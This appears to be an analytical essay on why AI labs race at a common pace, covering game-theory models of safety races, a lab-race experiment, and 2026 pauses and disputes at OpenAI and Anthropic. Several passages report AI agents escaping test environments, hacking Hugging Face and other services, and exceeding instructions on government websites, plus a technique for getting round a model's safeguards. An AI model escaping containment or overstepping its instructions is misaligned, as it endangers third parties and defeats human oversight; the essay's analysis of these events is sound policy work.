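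Apple has spent far less than the others. Its capital spending in the 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, less than an average month of Amazon's planned spending in 2026. In March 2025 it postponed an improved version of its voice assistant, Siri. By the middle of the year its shares had fallen by 18%, partly because of tariffs, and analysts at the research firm LightShed suggested replacing its chief executive, Tim Cook. That October the company's value passed $4 trillion for the first time, mainly because iPhones were selling well. Some of the press that had called Apple slow began to see its low spending as sensible. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base the new Siri on Google's Gemini models.

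Apple could stand apart because it sells phones and can buy AI from someone else. A frontier lab can't do the same because the model is its main product. Apple's restraint also did little to slow anyone down, and its contract gave Google another source of revenue.

Microsoft's retreat was smaller. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled data center leases. A month later, they said it had also given up projects that would have used about two gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but still planned to spend about $80 billion that financial year. Its shares fell only about 1% after the first report. According to TD Cowen, Google and Meta took over some of the capacity Microsoft had given up.

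The decision soon looked like a commercial mistake. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company would be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026. But when Microsoft reported record spending and slightly slower cloud growth in January 2026, its shares fell by 10% in a day. Investors wanted the growth but disliked the spending it required. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion in October 2026, but Fitzgerald attributes this to suppliers' late deliveries, so it was not another retreat.

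The penalties in these cases were short and much milder than Tiger's. All three companies had large profits from other businesses and did not need to raise money while they were out of favor. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside capital, have been closer to Tiger's position. Their investors cannot withdraw money at short notice, as Tiger's clients could, but they can decline to provide more.

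### Who pays when everyone is wrong?

When an investment boom collapses, investors bear most of the losses. Employees and lenders suffer too, but the assets remain. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected the surplus of fiber to take a long time to absorb. Meanwhile, the surplus made capacity cheap for anyone who needed it. If AI companies build too many data centers, their shareholders will lose money, and other people may get cheap computing power.

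A safety failure could hurt people who never invested in a lab or used its products. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion can release a model early, with a 99% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. If the lab can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, it gains about $19 billion on average by releasing early, while society as a whole loses about $30 billion.

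Investors therefore have a reason to restrain wasteful spending that they don't have when the danger is to outsiders. Microsoft's shareholders objected to a large bill in January 2026 because they were the ones paying it. The evaluators in Scharfstein and Stein's model at least want to find managers who invest well. Investors looking for the lab with the best returns may care little about how well its leader judges risks to everyone else.

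A cautious investor can also avoid the losses from a crash. Anyone who avoided technology shares in 1999 and could wait a year kept his money and could buy the same shares cheaply afterwards. A cautious lab, however, would still suffer from any disaster its rivals caused.

Spending heavily and taking safety risks are, in principle, separate decisions. A lab can use a new data center to serve existing models or to test them more thoroughly, and a lab with little money can still be reckless. But borrowing to build data centers makes it more expensive to slow down later, because lenders expect payment whether or not the next model is ready. A slowdown would therefore cost the labs less if they agreed to it before ordering chips rather than after.

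## Is the common pace of AI labs herding or ordinary competition?

The large AI companies raised their spending plans together in 2026, and their labs kept releasing models at similar speeds. At least five explanations could account for this common pace. The labs may simply be racing for profit or power. Each may be treating its rivals' spending as a sign that fast development will be profitable, which would be an information cascade. Leaders may fear being the only one to stop, as in reputational herding. Investors and staff may force a leader to keep up, even if he would rather slow down, by withholding money or leaving. Or a leader may sincerely believe that his lab is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if it leads.

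These motives predict different responses to the same event.

| Why the lab keeps pace | If rivals slow | If doubts become public | If the lab gains a long lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit or power | Presses on, unless the danger outweighs the gain | Little change | Can afford to slow somewhat |
| Information cascade | Slows, taking their caution as evidence | Slows, because spending no longer looks like confidence | Relies on its own judgement |
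| Reputational herding | Slows, because slowing no longer stands out | Slows a little, if observers believe the doubts | Still avoids being the only one to stop |
| Investors and staff | Slows, because it no longer looks slow by comparison | Depends on whether they share the doubts | Slows if it can still raise money and hire |
| Belief in its own safety | Slows if it feared those rivals | Little change | Spends the lead on safety |

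Most of these motives would lead a lab to slow down if its rivals did, so that response would not distinguish between them very well. Public doubt, which has already occurred, is a better test.

### Following rivals who seem to know more

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how sensible people can all copy a mistake, even if they care only about making the right choice. Suppose labs decide one after another whether to speed up. Speeding up is equally likely to be wise or foolish, and each lab's private research is right two times out of three. A lab that thinks the odds are even follows its own research.

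If the first two labs both speed up, the third can infer that both had favorable research. Even if its own research is unfavorable, it has two signs in favor and one against, so it puts the chance that speeding up is wise at 67% and follows. The fourth lab learns nothing from the third, which would have sped up whatever its own research showed, so it is in the same position. A hundred labs could follow, all relying on the research of the first two. A long line of labs deciding this way settles on the wrong choice 20% of the time, although the labs would almost never be wrong if they pooled what they knew.

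Such a herd is fragile because it rests on little evidence. If the third lab published its unfavorable research, a fourth lab with unfavorable research would count two favorable signs and two unfavorable ones, and would no longer have a reason to follow.

The leaders' statements of September 2026 should have weakened a cascade about danger in the same way, but they could have left a cascade about profit intact. A leader who knows that his rivals are frightened may still infer from their chip orders that they expect enormous demand.

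### Racing with less safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety a team would give up to be first. In their model, several teams try to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

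Suppose one of two teams is ahead by 0.2. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can just beat it by taking slightly less care than *s* − 0.2. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The leader is therefore secure as long as *s* is no more than 0.2/*e*. With enmity of 1, the leader sets *s* at 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5 the chance is 60%, and with enmity of 0.2 the leader can be fully careful.

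Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two teams know nobody's skill, including their own, both take a care level of 0.5. If they know both skills, the winner's care equals the gap between them, which averages 0.33, so teams that are nearly equal take almost no care. Adding teams also raises the danger. With five teams, care falls to 0.20 when no skills are known, and the winner's care averages 0.17 when all are known.

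Enmity can come from distrust as well as greed. A leader who sincerely thinks a rival would misuse AI puts a low value on that rival's victory, as does one who wants the profits, so the model predicts the same cuts to safety from both.

### When would profit-seeking firms slow down?

In the model by Armstrong and his coauthors, teams choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow the further above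 it the firm gets. The firms fear a disaster only because it would permanently end both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it. Once the firms are level, they advance exactly as fast as the threshold. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because waiting would take too long.

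Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 10% a year in profit growth from its own extra progress and loses 5% from its rival's. Racing therefore leaves them better off if the yearly risk is below 5%. A leader whose rival will race regardless loses the 5% either way, so it weighs the risk against the full 10%.

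| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race, and cannot keep pacing for good |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Can pace, but racing whatever happens is no longer stable |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that below 5%, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start tied at the threshold and discount future profits heavily enough, which in this example means a rate of nearly 100% a year. More patient firms might restrain themselves for a time, but not permanently.

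Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The firms can get stuck racing, which from outside would look much like herding, even though no investor compares them and neither has anything to learn from the other's choices.

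A firm can reduce the risk by slowing alone only if it is ahead, because the more capable firm determines the danger. Above the 10% threshold, a leader does better to slow for a while and resume racing before its lead runs out, even if its rival never slows. Amodei similarly argues that the democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China. But a leader far above the threshold would have to wait a long time while its existing systems remained dangerous, so it may prefer to keep racing.

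Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Higher risk and more patience also help. But if the risk grows steadily with distance above the threshold, it can still be an equilibrium for both firms to race, even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI system, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 30% and a yearly risk of 6%, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before progress becomes visible is less than about 17 months. If the yearly risk is 5.5%, the limit is about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Information helps here because firms can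 use it to respond to cheating, but it made the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams could use it only to decide how much safety to give up.

This version also assumes that an AI model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. That is too optimistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test. Hidden progress may therefore be worse than this version implies.

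The model is also pessimistic in one respect, because its firms care about a disaster only for the profit they would lose. Leaders who also cared about other people would pace at lower levels of risk. The model shows that ordinary competition is enough to produce a common pace, but not that competition is why the real labs move at a similar pace.

### Is racing always the best reply?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the assumption, often made by both Amodei's critics and his defenders, that a lab gains by racing whatever its rivals do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. The paper is mainly about countries and begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

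They then lower the payoff from a joint race from 2 to 1, because haste makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, misuse it or go to war over it. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its work.

With these numbers, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is no longer always strictly better, but it is never worse, so a player with any doubt about its rival would still race. Holding back is the better reply to a restrained rival only if the lone racer's payoff is below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The second argument is weaker for labs that are already racing.

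Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer gains by pressing ahead regardless of what the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. Computer-checked proofs establish what follows from those conditions. Whether the conditions hold for the labs depends on how dangerous the race is and how much a lone winner would gain, both of which are disputed.

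### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people online and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever had gone further won 100 points. The winner, or both players after a tie, risked losing everything they had earned. That risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a player who had always chosen unsafe development, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

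Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the strongest was players' response to their opponent's last move. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 80% higher odds of switching to unsafe development if her opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was less consistent.

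The players matched each other even though no employer or investor was judging them and each could see the other's progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Similar matching among AI labs would therefore not by itself be evidence of reputational herding or an information cascade.

Each player in the experiment risked only their own earnings, so it leaves out what worries people most about AI, the risk to everyone else. In the 10% version, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each, compared with 59 if both always played safe, so racing left both slightly better off. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their data do not show that one player's move caused the other's.

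### Doubts inside the labs

People sometimes misstate what they want because they fear what others will think, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. If many people do this at once, each may wrongly conclude that nobody else has doubts, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Either could keep AI labs moving at a pace that few of the people in them want.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave the most direct account of hidden doubt so far. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he named nobody,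 and people who fear AI may not want their own lab to stop.

Other senior staff said much the same that September and stayed, so they could evidently voice strong doubts without losing their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes both men.

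Emails released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show what some of the leaders told each other before there was a group of competing labs to follow. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk and Altman that he and his colleagues shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could use AI to create a dictatorship. These messages fit a sincere distrust of rivals better than a fear of standing out. However, they may not fully reflect the writers' private views, because both men wanted Musk's support and had reason to tell him what he already believed.

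Companies' behind-the-scenes lobbying may also suggest ordinary competition rather than herding. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, OpenAI's public statements exaggerate its wish for restraint.

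In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that senior staff knew of Balesni's work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, whom the letter credits with coining the term "pacing", had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account. She says she had already asked for her access to be removed and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

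OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo as well as a public statement.

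Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who are unsure what is allowed may keep quiet to be safe. Korbak and colleagues say this was already happening, though they have an obvious interest in the matter. Balesni's case also bears directly on a joint slowdown, which would require staff at rival labs to exchange more information than they normally do.

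### Did the September endorsements end the silence?

Kuran explained how a silence can break suddenly. Suppose five leaders each speak out only after a certain number of others have, and those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first leader speaks, then the second, and soon all five have spoken. If the second leader had needed two others to speak first, only the first would have spoken, even though the leaders' opinions would have been almost the same.

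Hassabis and Altman had spoken up months before Amodei's essay, so their quick replies to it revealed little new about their views, even though the replies look like this kind of chain reaction. Since September, no leader can have thought he was alone in wanting a slower industry, so pluralistic ignorance on that point poorly explains the pace since then.

The leaders may still misjudge what their rivals would do. A leader who speaks out after one other has done so might slow down only if three others do, and revealing that number loses him bargaining power. None of the September replies gave such a number. The leaders could therefore all know that the others were worried and still be wrong about how close they were to an agreement.

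Public approval for caution can also lead leaders to make false statements. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that some leaders speak of catastrophe because they would look foolish to their friends if they dismissed it, and that they accept the arguments without feeling that the people they love might die. On this view, the leaders exaggerate their fear, whereas Coxon says they understate it.

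The same text puts more weight on optimism and on growing used to danger. Amodei once estimated a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization. Bridge engineers usually aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. The text also notes that the people who thought in 2015 that AI might be very hard to control did not found OpenAI. If labs attract founders who expect things to go well, those founders may keep going without secretly wanting to stop. This is mostly a guess about what other people think, but Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to many of these founders before they started their companies.

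### What stops four chief executives from agreeing?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked of coordinating, "But pragmatically, what exactly is the difficulty?" She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all call AI a huge danger and are among the most powerful people in the industry. In her view, these four could talk to one another, even if an ordinary person might be helpless against an arms race.

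Reputational herding is a weak answer to her question. If the four companies stopped together, none would stand alone, so leaders who feared only standing alone should find an agreement unusually attractive. They had not agreed on a pace by December, which suggests that something else also prevented an agreement, or that the audiences they worry about compare them with companies outside the group, such as Meta and the Chinese labs.

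Incentives to cheat, distrust between leaders and possible government opposition explain the labs' common pace better than herding does. A lab that expects to profit from cheating will not keep an agreement that nobody can check. Leaders who distrust each other's motives would also struggle to keep one, and Musk and Altman have fought each other in court. The government may also object. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not.

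The four may also have less power than they seem to. According to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026), the cost of the race was pushing the labs to sell shares to the public. Axios also reported that by July, about 40% of the stock market's value depended on expectations about AI. If a chief executive agreed to stop, his board or investors might replace him with someone who would not.

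Investor pressure is hard to separate from reputational herding, because investors are also the people whose opinion of a leader matters most. A leader who says he cannot slow down because investors would punish him might mean that they would doubt his judgement, or that they would correctly expect lower profits. Comparing him with a leader whom investors cannot remove would help, but the obvious candidate, Mark Zuckerberg, does not express the same doubts about the pace.

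How rivals respond when one lab slows down would only partly show whether the common pace is herding or ordinary competition. If they slowed too, they might be responding to the evidence, protecting their reputations or moving to a pace they had wanted all along.

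## What has happened when an AI lab slowed down alone?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held things back in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. The main cases, in the order the labs announced them, were these:

| Announced | Lab | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks, until a guarded version was ready |
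| July–August | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs |
| September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Sale of shares to the public | Until 2027 at the earliest |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it had better safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
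| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos was too powerful for public release. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, Fable 5 topped every major benchmark, so no rival's public model had overtaken it during the wait. The wait doesn't seem to have deterred investors either. On 1 June, with Mythos still restricted, Anthropic filed for a share offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

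But Anthropic only delayed selling the model, which did not necessarily slow its research. A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and rivals learn less from a model they cannot try.

Anthropic's caution did not spare it from government restrictions. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, so the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws. The episode is weak evidence for The Next Web's conclusion that being the safety-conscious lab makes a company a target, because the trouble began with a model Anthropic had just released.

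### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. The first time was after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. It stopped some training again in September, after agents escaped once more and the company found that others had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites.

Smaller training runs and product work continued during the first pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework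 committed OpenAI to pause development at that level. A published rule like this helps a leader who fears slowing down alone, because they can tell investors that they are keeping a promise.

OpenAI said the work had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of this size. The new safeguards are a bigger burden because they add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. If that applied to all training, the same computers would do about 17% less of it, whereas a two-week stop loses about 4% of a year's training time.

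OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only about two weeks after describing the pause, and Axios reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Before the release, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

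Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the start of September. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, one in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies now seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow so much that customers left for a rival.

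It is hard to say whether Anthropic was following OpenAI, since each lab had its own incidents to respond to. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had escaped from tests. This timing fits Rajan's account of banks, in which admitting a loss is easier once others have admitted theirs, but OpenAI's announcement may instead have prompted the other labs to search their own records.

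OpenAI's second pause came on 25 or 26 September, hours after it disclosed the incidents involving government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first pause had proved insufficient. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

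Between the pauses, on 12 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment", given what safety was going to require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the preceding days (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so the delay let OpenAI's main rival raise money from public investors first. However, a private company has no share price to fall when it announces a pause.

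### Anthropic's steps in November

Eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced a delay that no accident had forced. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a framework for legislation and described what the company was already doing alone. It had postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

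The second step concerns recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step.

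Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it did more testing. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Moving researchers is probably a better sign of seriousness than a short delay, because it reduces the effort that goes into making models more capable for as long as they stay in their new roles.

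The shares rose on the day of the announcement. Reuters reported them up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, and they closed up 15.9% at $106.45. This is weak evidence of how investors judged the announcement, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and their price was swinging widely. The week before, they had fallen below the $83 offer price and then recovered to about $92 by Friday's close, a rise of more than 10% before Amodei had published anything.

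Investors may also have been reacting to other news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumors spread in the industry over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but traders who believed them may have bought shares because Anthropic's technology seemed further ahead than they had realized. Others may have liked the proposed laws, which large companies can comply with more easily than small ones. We would need to compare share prices with the rest of the market over several such delays to tell what investors thought of slowing down.

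### How much time does the delay gain?

Investors would have had little to punish if the delay barely set Anthropic back. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that putting off pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when the training run starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, Anthropic is giving up much less of its lead than that comparison suggests.

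The 14-day wait may matter more if Anthropic applies it to every new model. Even so, each wait sets the lab back by less than 14 days, because the lab can use its older models in the meantime. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose fewer than five days. Over six generations, they lose about four weeks.

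Lifland's far more detailed forecasts are of the same order.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and thinks it also gives Anthropic useful practice at pacing.

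Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was far less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses control, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, so the policy gains less than three months even on assumptions he regards as generous. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50.

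Anthropic was also speeding up for other reasons. METR had estimated earlier in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a lab that stopped work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what work the delay interrupts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage of the essay on the forum LessWrong. A commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic can check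 this more easily than the public can.

### The promise Anthropic gave up

In February, two months before it withheld Mythos, Anthropic dropped its firmest promise to stop alone. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. Anthropic promised that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

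The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk but, according to The Next Web, commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer seemed to make sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument is about competition, not about the danger having shrunk or Anthropic looking foolish if it stopped alone.

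Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model because its safeguards were not yet good enough, which is roughly what the old policy would have required. But this time it can end the delay whenever it likes without breaking a promise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei presents the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and outsiders have no test to apply.

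Weakening the policy may also have made it harder for Amodei to slow down. Under the old rule, he could have told shareholders he had no choice, as OpenAI could in August. Now every delay is his own decision, and he takes the blame if it turns out badly.

### Racing in order to set an example

Critics ask why Anthropic builds frontier models at all, and Amodei answers with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and relying on market-like forces to spread them, not getting to safe AI before somebody else gets to unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says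 customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is the same peer pressure as in reputational herding, but it favors caution. Rivals copy a practice because a valuable audience compares them and thinks worse of those without it. There is some evidence that this happens. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework within three months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, and later had to pause under that framework. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators soon after Amodei made it, and a White House accord then urged the industry to take similar steps. It is unclear how much recruits influenced either case.

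A slowdown should be harder to spread this way. A lab gives up little by admitting evaluators and gains nothing by refusing when its rivals agree. But when one lab slows down, its rivals can gain customers by not following, so recruits would have to care enough about slowing down to outweigh that gain.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race on safety, which pushes its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a poor tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a lab can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz worries, too, that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that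 they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

Several prominent safety researchers, the kind of people the strategy is supposed to attract, broke with Anthropic during 2026. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If that opinion spreads among researchers, a lab that wants to hire them will have to do more than Anthropic does.

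### Should a lab stop altogether?

Häggström objects most to Amodei making the longer wait conditional on competitors doing the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. In the autumn's debate over what OpenAI and Anthropic should do, he sides with those who want them to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

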